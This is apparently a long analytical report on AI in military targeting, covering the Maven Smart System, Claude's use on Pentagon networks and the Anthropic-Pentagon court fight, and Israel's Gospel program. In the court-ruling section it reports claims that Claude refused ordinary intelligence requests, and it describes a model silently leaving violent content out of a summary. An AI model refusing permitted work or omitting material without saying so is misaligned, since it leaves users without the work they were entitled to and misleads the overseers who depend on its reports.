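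Both studies examine what software could do, not how it performs in use, and neither is about choosing targets. Still, the finding probably carries over to the ranked list of weapons in MSS. If a rocket battery keeps its ammunition count in a private spreadsheet, the algorithm may put an empty battery at the top of the list, or leave out a full one. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley made a similar admission about the Pentagon as a whole at a conference in September 2026. He said the military was good at tactical uses of AI, but "What we're not good at is understanding the entire data architecture," and gave supply chains as an example. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told the same conference that one of the biggest challenges was computing power, because the department can't train models on classified data in commercial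 data centres. He and CSET can both be right, because he was talking about building models and CSET about supplying data to software that already works.

CSET recommends that the CDAO overcome bureaucratic barriers to sharing and put support teams at the major commands. It also recommends deploying such tools in command centres during real operations, so that users gain experience and engineers get feedback. This is a sensible way to improve a resupply program, but it is riskier for targeting because the mistakes engineers learn from may kill civilians.

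### Twenty people and two thousand

Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Maven Smart System* dates the start of MSS to late 2020, when the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and a Marine force used it in the first of the Scarlet Dragon exercises. General Kurilla, who led the corps at the time, had told his staff that he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps", and he later took elements of Maven with him to CENTCOM. Soldiers and software companies developed the system together during the exercises, and CSET credits this collaboration for much of the system's success.

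CSET researcher Emelia Probasco studied the exercises. Her paper *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) reports that the corps used MSS to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell handled targets that staff had to strike quickly, and it has a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". CSIS quotes the passage and calls it the most striking public measure of the productivity gains from MSS.

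Probasco gathered the evidence by observing the corps, conducting anonymous interviews, and reading press reports and contract notices. The comparison is therefore a reported claim by an outside analyst with good access, not the result of a controlled test in which two teams worked through the same targets, one with the software and one without.

The comparison also probably favours the newer cell, because the conditions differed. The 2003 cell was fighting a war against an enemy who could hide, and its targets had not been set up for it, whereas the corps was in an exercise. In the 20 years between them, the military also gained better satellites, more drones and faster data links, so MSS can't explain the whole difference. The two headcounts may not cover the same jobs either. The 2003 cell "benefitted from" its 2,000 people, which suggests that many of them worked elsewhere and supplied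 it. The corps' 20 were the people in the cell itself, and may not include the engineers, labellers of training images and intelligence staff who support MSS.

Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said in March 2026 that before such software, analysts spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and only 3 percent analysing it. If MSS had eliminated all the gathering, each person could have analysed about 33 times as much, which is less than the hundredfold gain of replacing 2,000 people with 20. Taken literally, the figures imply that the rest of the gain came from software doing part of the analysis, from a difference in who was counted, or from people giving each target less thought. Cukor's percentages were as much a figure of speech as a measurement, so this calculation proves nothing by itself. But it shows why the source of the saved time matters, since skipping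 a second look at the video is riskier than no longer retyping coordinates.

Most importantly, the comparison doesn't show how many of the corps' targets were real, how many it missed, or whether the 2003 cell did better or worse. The exercise's organisers are well placed to find out, because they know where they put the targets. CSIS concludes that MSS speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence is about speed and staffing. The conclusion may be true. Probasco fairly points out that the manual process could also introduce errors, from collecting data to matching munitions and obtaining permission. That is a reason to expect fewer mistakes with MSS, but a count of mistakes would be better evidence, and the figures journalists have obtained on the accuracy of Maven's image detection give some reason to want one.

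Later versions of the claim are less precise. *Beyond Targeting* describes a 20-person team doing what "had required a team of 2,000", omitting the earlier wording "benefitted from". CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'*, a commentary by academics, says the corps reduced "a team of 2,000 to just 20", but the corps never had a team of 2,000.

### A thousand decisions an hour

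Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes the same CSET study as saying that the "ultimate goal" is for soldiers and software to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. This was an ambition in 2024, and the study did not report that anyone had reached it. The headline changes the decisions into targets. A tactical decision might be to strike a launcher, leave it alone, move a drone or send a battery more shells, so 1,000 decisions could involve far fewer than 1,000 targets.

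Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* calculates that 1,000 decisions an hour means one every 3.6 seconds, and says a remark by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, "seemingly confirmed" that the military has reached that benchmark. Cooper had said only that, with such tools, work that once took hours or even days now takes seconds. He gave no number of decisions or hourly rate. The work he described could be a document search that an officer runs twice a day, so his remark doesn't show how many decisions the military makes in an hour.

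Even on the first day of the war in Iran, when CSIS says US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of MSS, the average was about 42 an hour. But one strike may involve many decisions, so the published strike totals neither confirm the goal nor rule it out.

The 3.6-second figure assumes that one person makes all the decisions in turn. If 50 officers shared the work, each would make 20 decisions an hour, with three minutes for each. That may be plenty of time to choose between two aircraft but far too little to decide whether a man is a combatant. An hourly goal doesn't distinguish between these decisions, so a commander who wanted to ensure enough time for the harder ones would have to set a minimum.

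### Two of six steps

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute and Airwars published the report *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. Some coverage took from it the claim that people now control only two of the six steps of the kill chain. For example, on the Russian technology site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) claimed in the headline of *Человек в контуре — только на бумаге* ("The human in the loop exists only on paper") that AI already runs the other four.

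His article is more careful than its headline. It explains that the report took the figure from a recent book on US military AI, probably Manson's, and that the figure applies only to some unspecified operations. In those operations, people took a direct part in two steps, partly supervised a third, and left the remaining three to software. The figure of "four of six" therefore counts the partly supervised step as the software's. The book is serious reporting, and the claim may well be accurate for those operations, but it doesn't support a general statement about how US forces choose targets, still less one about armed forces in general.

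The report describes a fictional war between two neighbouring countries and does not study MSS or any other real system. It sets out what AI Now Institute calls an "abstract kill chain", which deliberately doesn't copy the official steps of any state. The stages are data collection, surveillance, intelligence, selection, strike and assessment. They don't match the six steps of US doctrine, so a count of steps on one list doesn't apply to the other.

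*Virtual Intelligence and the Kill Chain*, an earlier essay by chorrocks, gives another list of steps: identify a target, locate it, filter out unlawful targets, prioritize the rest, assign them to units, and fire. According to the essay, AI performs all of these except the legal filter and the order to fire. This also makes two human steps out of six, but in the Pentagon's demonstration a person also picks the weapon after the software has ranked the options. "Assign" therefore counts as a human step only if the count is based on who chooses an option rather than what proposes it.

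We couldn't learn much about the quality of the checking from the number of steps. In the report's fictional scenario, the machine translation of an intercepted text message contains the words "launching soon." The analyst can see the original but doesn't speak the dialect, and the translator is away. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence against the phone's owner, skips part of it, and confirms the software's suggestion. A commander quickly signs off. An auditor would find a human in the loop at two points, but neither person tested the translation that started the case.

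In comments that Antipov reports, co-author Sophia Goodfriend says that the person at the end of the chain judges what other algorithms have already collected, translated and filtered, and cannot easily see earlier errors. Suppose four programs each get their step right nine times out of ten. If any mistake spoils the result, the mistakes are independent, and nobody catches them, the whole chain is right only about two times in three. Human review is meant to catch those mistakes, but the story shows how it can fail.

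Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, draws a stronger conclusion. She told the broadcaster Democracy Now! that the distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is "pretty superficial in practice", because people under time pressure tend to approve what the software recommends. She also put the baseline accuracy of such systems at 30 to 60 percent, which she considers not very different from indiscriminate targeting. That range resembles published scores for image detection, which don't measure the share of strikes that hit a lawful target. The two figures would match only if people approved every box the software drew and considered no other evidence. Outsiders don't know whether staff behave this way, and the story, though plausible, was written to show that they could and isn't evidence that they do.

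Cooper said of the war in Iran that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". This does not answer the critics, because it would be just as true of the operation in the story.

### How far MSS had spread by autumn 2026

CSIS reports that MSS had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Mazol said it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by 22 September, and he connected the increase to the war in Iran. Palantir claims that the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years. The January figure fits that claim almost exactly, but the September figure is a little low unless the actual number was well over 100,000.

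Most of the 100,000 people who use MSS probably don't choose targets. DefenseScoop found that an intelligence battalion of the 82nd Airborne Division uses tools it built in MSS to keep track of its personnel, equipment and property. The Marine Corps has replaced its manual method of filing situation reports with a Maven application. It is therefore somewhat misleading to say that 100,000 people use an AI targeting system. The number is still significant because it shows how much the US military depends on the platform, and a force that keeps its property records and its targets in one company's software will find it hard to leave.

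The Marines have also widened their access to MSS. Daniel Terrill, a Military Times contributor, reports that a licence in force since 1 October 2026 lets every command in the service, including the reserves, use the system on any network that its staff may use. Under the earlier arrangement, from August 2025, only certain units had access, and only through the military's secret-level network. About 5,500 Marines used MSS in the month before a training summit in August 2026. Terrill describes MSS as owned by the government and developed by Palantir, which seems inconsistent with the government paying for licences. Perhaps the government owns some parts, such as the data and the applications that units build, and Palantir owns the underlying platform.

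Feinberg's memo of 9 March 2026 ordered the Pentagon to make MSS a program of record, a formally approved program with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. That status makes a tool harder to cancel than one funded contract by contract. Eight days before the deadline, Harper reported the order but not its completion. The published figures can overstate spending on MSS. Palantir's Maven contract has had a ceiling of more than $1 billion since May 2025, but that is the most the Pentagon may spend, and according to CSIS the Pentagon added the MSS work to the contract only in the autumn. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for MSS and another battle-management platform, the Joint Fires Network, together.

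US allies also use MSS. NATO bought a version for its own military command in 2025. *Как искусственный интеллект меняет правила ведения войны* ("How artificial intelligence is changing the rules of war"), an article in the Russian magazine Эксперт, overstates this purchase by saying that MSS had entered service with the NATO countries. The purchase did not equip the national armies of the alliance's 32 members.

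Through its ASGARD project, the British Army aims to connect sensors, decision software and weapons so that its units can find and strike targets sooner. ASGARD is separate from MSS but has the same aim. The army promises that its new targeting technology will increase lethality, but this is a goal, not a test result. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) observes that public attention tends to focus on the platforms that combine data for targeting staff. Armies also need trained targeting staff, their own intelligence and enough weapons within reach, none of which software supplies.

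The Pentagon now presents MSS as a core part of CJADC2, which was Feinberg's stated reason for making it a permanent program. GAO's April 2025 audit found other problems with CJADC2 besides the lack of a way to measure progress. According to CSIS's summary, the military departments were duplicating one another's efforts, rules on data were too restrictive, and staff knew little about what others had learned from experiments. The audit predates Feinberg's memo and most of the growth in users, so it can't show whether the Pentagon has since fixed these problems. A shared platform could well reduce the duplication, but it wouldn't necessarily loosen the rules on data. Commands can all have MSS accounts and still withhold from one another the information needed to complete the map, an obstacle CSET also encountered a year later. In his memo, Feinberg also told the Pentagon's technology chief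 to consider moving MSS into a "potential" CJADC2 program office.

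## Claude and other language models inside the targeting software

The Maven Smart System (MSS) also contains a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. The model has been Claude, made by the San Francisco company Anthropic. Anthropic spent much of 2026 fighting the Pentagon in court over the terms on which the military could use Claude. Court records from the case contain some facts about Claude's military use, but most claims about what it did in particular operations still come from journalism.

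### What a language model adds to image detection

Suppose Maven's recognition models have logged 3,000 possible missile launchers in a month, each with a label, place, time and confidence score. An analyst wants to know which of them moved at night and returned to the same woods. The analyst could filter the entries by hand or ask a programmer for help. With a language model, the analyst can type the question instead, and the model can turn it into a search, read the results and write an answer.

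The model can answer a question like this from the log alone, without the video. If most of the entries are false alerts, which is quite possible given Maven's published figures, it may find a pattern in the movements of ordinary lorries and describe it fluently. Its answer usually won't include a confidence score, unlike a detection box on a screen, which comes with one.

Sean Batir, Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) until 2025, described similar benefits to Manson. He said language models can process thousands of detections, find patterns over time, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. Interpretations and courses of action are much harder to check than search results, because no list of correct answers exists when the analyst asks.

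Palantir connects language models to MSS through software called the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). CSIS read unpublished Palantir documentation on several of the tools and looked at the company's public demonstrations.

| Function | What the language model does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Threads | Works on documents that a user uploads | Palantir's documentation, as CSIS describes it |
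| Maven Agent Studio | Runs assistants that can use an organisation's own information and tools | The same documentation |
| Maven Logic | Powers functions that staff can build without writing code | The same documentation |
| Machine-Assisted Disclosure | Powers a library of rules on sharing intelligence with other countries | The same documentation |
| Patterns and courses of action | Reads many detections and suggests what they mean | Batir's interview with Manson |
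| Questions about detections from other companies' software | Answers them and recommends next steps | Examples in a Palantir blog post, March 2026 |
| Planning by conversation | Reports on the battlefield, proposes plans and helps to carry them out | Palantir's 2023 demonstration, which was notional |

In Palantir's 2023 demonstration video, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives proposed courses of action, and starts parts of a plan from the same window. Palantir was illustrating capabilities it planned to build, so the video is good evidence of what the company wanted to sell, but it can't show what officers were using in Iran three years later.

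The documentation is better evidence that the tools exist, although readers have to rely on CSIS for its contents. It doesn't show who uses them or for what. An officer could give Maven Threads a file on a suspected headquarters or a maintenance manual for a truck.

### The fivefold gain in speed

An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS repeats this one person's estimate without giving a baseline or a unit, so it could refer to minutes per target, targets per day or the number of staff. The official's agency ran Maven's image models but not its text functions, so the official may have known more about the tenfold gain than the fivefold one.

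If the two gains multiply, targeting should be 50 times faster. But CSIS reports that on the first day of the war in Iran, when Claude was reportedly part of the system, the US could strike ten times as many targets as it could before MSS. Both figures could be right if the language model speeds up only desk work, such as reading reports and drafting options, because preparing files five times faster doesn't give a headquarters five times as many aircraft.

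### Claude on classified networks

Claude's presence on the Pentagon's secret networks is documented. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude there through AIP, and CSIS describes Anthropic as the first company to put a leading AI model on such networks. The firmest source is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out facts that neither side disputed. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company in July 2025 worth up to $200 million.

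In April 2026, federal appeals judges in Washington wrote that the Department of War had begun using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", a passage reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly listed intelligence analysis, simulation, cyber operations and "operational planning" among its uses, according to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*. Operational planning can mean choosing targets, but it can also mean working out fuel and transport.

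Amodei may not know much more than that. According to the undisputed facts, Anthropic can't see the prompts that military users write or directly observe how the Pentagon uses the model. Anthropic's assurances about Claude's role in any given strike would therefore depend on what its customers had told it.

### The raid in Venezuela

US special operations forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, in a raid on 3 January 2026, according to Scientific American. *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also dates the raid to January and notes that the Wall Street Journal first reported Claude's involvement on 13 February. CSIS dates the capture to February, probably because it confused the date of the raid with the date of that report.

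The Journal reported that forces had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. It is unclear what Claude did, and it may have summarised documents weeks before the operation or worked on the plan itself. The NYU centre refers to help in planning and executing the operation, which could cover almost anything. According to Pirate Wires, such models usually help users navigate Palantir's software and make tasks like data-mining easier. CSIS mentions only "an unspecified Palantir system", so Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) goes further than the better-sourced accounts when it names MSS. Anthropic told the Journal that it couldn't comment on any specific operation.

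Afterwards someone at Anthropic contacted Palantir, and accounts differ about why. BGR, citing the news site Semafor, reports that an employee asked about the role of Anthropic's platform. The NYU centre, citing Axios, writes that the company wanted to raise concerns. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, saw the contact as a challenge. In a memo of 2 March he complained that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations, even though their contract allowed that use.

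Lin examined the complaint without naming the operation. She found nothing in the record to show whether the question was about Claude's ability, the law, morality or something else, and noted that Michael had identified no attempt to stop the use. The government didn't dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic had no objection. Il Foglio reports that the appeals court in Washington did name the Maduro raid in its opinion, so all these accounts very likely concern the same conversation.

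### Target lists in the war against Iran

The US campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had six months to phase them out, so it could have kept using Claude in the first weeks of the war without violating the order. CSIS cites press reports that it did so through MSS. Officials have been less specific. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Admiral Cooper on "a variety of advanced AI tools" and Cameron Stanley on how Maven combines data and proposes courses of action, but neither quotation mentions Claude.

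Klare himself goes further, writing that commanders can use Claude and Maven together to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. He says that after a strike the system can review damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. He names no source for this passage, so readers can't tell whether it is based on an operation, an interview or a sales presentation.

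The claim is plausible, since a language model can sort written files by almost any criterion. But MSS also has a recommendation algorithm that ranks weapons, and Palantir's documentation lists "target management" and "generative AI" as separate capabilities, so other software may do the ranking. Sorting 200 targets that analysts have already checked is mostly clerical, although someone still has to define "strategic importance". The risk is greater if the model nominates new targets from reports, because a mistake could then put a civilian building on the list.

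There is less support for the claim that Claude drafts legal justifications for strikes. Neither Klare nor CSIS describes such a function. The closest feature in Palantir's documentation is a library of rules on sharing intelligence with allies, which don't address whether an attack is lawful. An officer could upload a target file and ask for a paragraph in the style of a legal review, but that possibility isn't evidence that anyone has done so or that a lawyer relied on the result.

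Asia Times (2026) states as fact that the military used Palantir and Claude to plan the attack on Iran. The court record contradicts two claims in the same passage, that Anthropic demanded that nobody use its system for lethal operations of any kind and that the company has no security clearances.

### The two limits

The Pentagon's version of Anthropic's usage policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, another Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

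Anthropic's terms limited autonomous warfare but allowed Claude to help with targeting by summarising reports, ranking targets or drafting a plan, as long as a person approved each strike. The dispute therefore does not show that the Pentagon had used Claude to fire weapons by itself, or that Anthropic objected to Claude having any part in choosing targets. Critics such as Heidy Khlaaf doubt that such approval means much in practice, and they have reason to think that the limit protects fewer people than it seems to.

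Amodei's main argument to the Pentagon was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that commanders, within the law, decide how to use a weapon or tool, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to overrule them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael gave a more concrete reason, saying that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a limit. The officials' alarm is understandable, because a launcher may drive away while an officer waits for the company to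 answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and Trump and Hegseth announced the ban on 27 February. *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the designation as the first of an American company.

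### The rulings in California and Washington

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Lin ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. The law in that case defines the risk as an adversary sabotaging or subverting a system. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the evidence showed that the company can't access, change or shut down a model after delivery. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before approving it for use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them.

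The appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. Its case concerned a broader law, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude not to perform tasks the military needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her objection that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* apparently misstates her argument as the opposite.

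According to *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a PJ Media opinion article, the record in the Washington case describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Such requests are ordinary in intelligence work, and Anthropic developed Claude Gov to handle more of them. Lin, by contrast, found that, outside the contract talks, government customers had given Anthropic only positive feedback on Claude's performance. She traced refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to the commercial version and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix them. The two accounts are compatible if most of the refusals came from the commercial version or from before Claude Gov, but PJ Media doesn't date the refusals it describes.

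The judges also meant different things by restrictions. Lin described the usage policy, a contract that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. The Washington majority pointed to restrictions that the company "encodes" into Claude, and training does influence what a model will refuse. An open refusal is a nuisance for a targeting cell, but staff can see it and turn to another tool. It would be worse if a model left the violent part of an intercepted message out of a summary, because the reader might never know. No account of the case reports such an omission.

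At a hearing on 30 July, government lawyers called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). They were arguing against Anthropic, but the point applies to every supplier's model. If the Pentagon's tests can't rule out hidden sabotage or accidental faults in Claude, they can't rule them out in its replacement either.

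On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may continue to remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't extend the ban to the rest of the federal government.

### Which model replaces Claude

It is unclear from public evidence which company's model has replaced Claude in MSS. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Later that month the California court suspended the measures challenged there, but the separate designation in the Washington case stayed in force. ETV Bharat reports that the Pentagon began removing Claude earlier in 2026.

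SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have all agreed to supply models for classified networks. These agreements allow the models onto the networks, but engineers still have to connect them to Palantir's tools. CSIS leaves open which company's model, if any, will run in MSS. Il Foglio wrote on 29 September that OpenAI had replaced Anthropic, but gave no source. Michael has said that the Pentagon had depended on a single AI supplier and couldn't "turn on a few other models that easily". Palantir claims that its software works with many models. A contract or official statement naming the model in MSS would settle the question.

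Some of what Claude made may remain after Claude itself is removed. CSIS raises the possibility that the government has used Anthropic's coding tools to write or test parts of MSS, but neither the government nor its suppliers have confirmed this. The evidence is indirect. Michael praised Claude's coding in March, and Palantir's tools would make such use possible. But Lin's undisputed facts establish that defence contractors supply products they created with Anthropic's technology "to various degrees".

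## The Gospel: Israel's generator of building targets

The Gospel is the English name for Habsora, a program that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) use to search their intelligence for buildings and other structures they might attack. Maven's recognition models pick out objects in images, whereas the Gospel flags a particular flat, workshop or tower block as possibly connected to an armed group, which a picture alone rarely shows. A separate tool, Lavender, identifies people as possible targets. Some of the most quoted claims are on the record because Israeli officers spoke proudly about their new ways of producing targets before the war that began on 7 October 2023. Claims about how officers used the Gospel in that war come mostly from anonymous sources.

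### The target centre before the war

The Military Intelligence Directorate opened a Targets Center in March 2019, according to JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month as it did in a year’*. The IDF's Momentum programme already aimed to let forces destroy a target "within seconds" of a sensor identifying it, according to *Algorithmic targeting* (2025) by GRIP, a Belgian peace research group. Human Rights Watch found a 2020 article on the military's website about a tool closely resembling the Gospel, and a 2023 article that named it. The IDF (2024) says it first used the Gospel operationally in 2021, during an operation in Gaza.

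The Jerusalem Post's *A new kind of ‘bank’* (2023) describes a reporter's visit to the centre a few months before the war. About 200 soldiers worked there. Before 2019 they had been spread across many sites, and the air force might write down a target by hand over the telephone and then type it into its own system. The IDF's briefers said that AI could connect reports from different collectors, or search for a detail as small as a "white closed porch". They claimed that it took three minutes to "incriminate" a new target, down from 24 hours. Staff still rechecked a target shortly before an attack to make sure it hadn't moved and no civilians had arrived.

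Three minutes can't cover all the work on a target. The same briefers said the centre produced about 100 approved targets in ten days. If all 200 soldiers worked on them, each target took 20 working days of staff time. Presumably the software finds the connections in minutes and people spend much longer on the rest. The newspaper acknowledged that faster work could bring more errors or lower standards, and reported that the IDF believed its standards were higher than ever.

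### From "produce targets" to "suggests"

On 2 November 2023, less than a month into the war, the IDF spokesperson said that the Gospel "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call quoted the statement later that month in their investigation *'A mass assassination factory'*. According to *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, the military's stated goal was a "complete match" between the Gospel's recommendation and the analyst's. A match is reassuring only if the analyst reached a conclusion independently, because an analyst who defers to the software (automation bias) would also match it.

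The IDF describes the Gospel more modestly in its June 2024 article, last updated on 19 October 2026. It says the Gospel "suggests" that an analyst research certain objects that are more likely to have a military connection. According to the IDF, the analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result, and the tools cannot "select or generate targets on their own". Both descriptions could be accurate if "targets" in 2023 meant candidates for an analyst to study. But the military itself chose the earlier wording, so it was reasonable for journalists to write that software produced targets.

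The military also calls it "completely false" that the tools autonomously select targets. +972 reported that the Gospel could generate targets "almost automatically" but that a person looked at each one before an attack, so the disagreement is about how carefully that person looked.

| Step | The IDF's account | What unnamed sources told +972 | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The software combines datasets that analysts have already assessed | It handles more than tens of thousands of officers could | Which data, and how old |
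| Proposal | It suggests objects to research | It recommends sites to bomb, including the homes of suspected militants | The model and its error rate |
| Analyst's review | The analyst checks the suggestion independently | Staff use a checklist and need not spend long on each target | The time taken and the share rejected |
| Approval | An intelligence officer approves the target, then a commander decides on the strike | A general directive sets how many civilian deaths are acceptable | How often commanders refuse |
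| Strike | Staff assess the expected harm each time | The target file already gives the expected deaths | How the estimates compare with the results |

+972 spoke to seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. One, who had worked in the target centre, said staff had no time to "delve deep" and felt their superiors judged them by the number of targets. A former officer described a "mass assassination factory" that put quantity before quality. Some of the sources had served only in earlier operations, and the article doesn't always make clear which war a remark concerns. The Guardian published similar allegations. Christopher Elliott's essay *Expedient or Reckless* treats the two outlets' reports as a single body of evidence, so readers can't tell from it whether the Guardian had independent confirmation.

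Elliott, a war crimes researcher, suggests that the IDF is describing how the process should work, while the sources are describing how officers used it under pressure. This explains most of the conflicts in the table, but one remains. A source told +972 that under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike every target with five or fewer predicted civilian deaths in its file. The IDF says that its procedures forbid strikes by category without an individual assessment. If the source is right, then either officers broke the procedures or the individual assessment consisted only of checking the predicted number of deaths.

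### How the software might work

Nobody outside the military has published a description of the Gospel's model. Human Rights Watch thinks it probably uses "positive unlabeled learning", but bases this on what it knows about a tool for rating people and concedes that less information is available about the Gospel. In positive unlabeled learning, engineers give a program some confirmed examples, such as known weapons stores, and many unchecked buildings. The program learns what the confirmed examples have in common and looks for the same features in the unchecked buildings. Its false alarms are hard to count because nobody has established which of the unchecked buildings are harmless.

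Elliott imagines a simpler program that alerts the analyst when satellite images, phone records and informants' reports repeatedly link a militant to the same address. In many cases that would be the family home. The IDF says its tools produce no intelligence an analyst couldn't otherwise obtain, which fits this version better. But the search for a white porch sounds more like image recognition, and the Gospel may well do both.

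An analyst who receives a list of reports can read them and judge whether the informant was reliable, but one who receives a score based on learned features may have nothing to read. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that a model could make targeting more transparent by giving a degree of certainty, but only if analysts and commanders understand how it reached both the target and the score.

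Tal Mimran, an Israeli academic who defends the process, says that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject proposals. Elliott's summary of his account doesn't include how often. The rate matters because if 100 proposals arrived in a day and ten were wrong, a team that rejected only one or two would miss at least eight of the mistakes.

### A hundred targets a day

Aviv Kochavi, the IDF's recently retired chief of staff, gave the best-known figure for Israeli targeting in an interview that The Jewish Press (2024) dates to 30 June 2023. Ynet's *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says* reports that he said the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new "machine" had generated 100 a day. Kochavi was describing Guardian of the Walls, the 11-day operation of May 2021, so his figure doesn't measure the Gospel's output in the war that began later.

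Kochavi used "machine" to mean the whole Targeting Directorate, which he described as "a unit comprising hundreds of officers and soldiers, powered by AI capabilities". He didn't name the Gospel in that passage. He added that the military attacked half of the new targets, so the figure of 100 is not a count of strikes. +972's quotation of the interview omits that remark. Kochavi didn't explain whether a target counted as soon as software proposed it or only after an officer had approved it. The other half were not necessarily rejected, because some may have been waiting for an aircraft when the fighting stopped.

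Going from 50 targets a year to 100 a day is, taken literally, a 730-fold increase. Other official figures are much smaller. According to JNS, Kochavi told a conference in November 2022 that the centre now produced a year's worth of targets "in a month or two", which is six to twelve times as fast. The briefers who spoke to The Jerusalem Post claimed a tenfold increase in targets found and approved, from 10 in ten days to about 100. Kochavi's larger figure probably comes from comparing a war with quiet years. In wartime, rocket crews reveal themselves by firing, and commanders move to new hiding places, which the military then has to find. The figure of 50 must also have left out many targets, since at that rate the targets Israel struck in Gaza in 2014 would have taken a century to prepare.

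+972 collected the number of targets that Israel struck in each war. The last column is a simple division.

| Operation in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

In 2021, when the IDF first used the Gospel in an operation, the daily rate of bombing was no higher than in some earlier wars. The rate roughly tripled in 2023, but that war had far larger aims. The software may have had more effect on how long the bombing could last. Intelligence sources told +972 that the air force had run out of worthwhile targets after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. According to The Jewish Press, two people familiar with the 2023 campaign told the Washington Post that AI refilled the target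 list quickly enough for the bombing to continue without interruption. This is plausible, but the air force reportedly ran short in 2021 even with the Gospel. If the directorate was adding 100 targets a day, that should not have happened unless many of the new targets weren't worth attacking.

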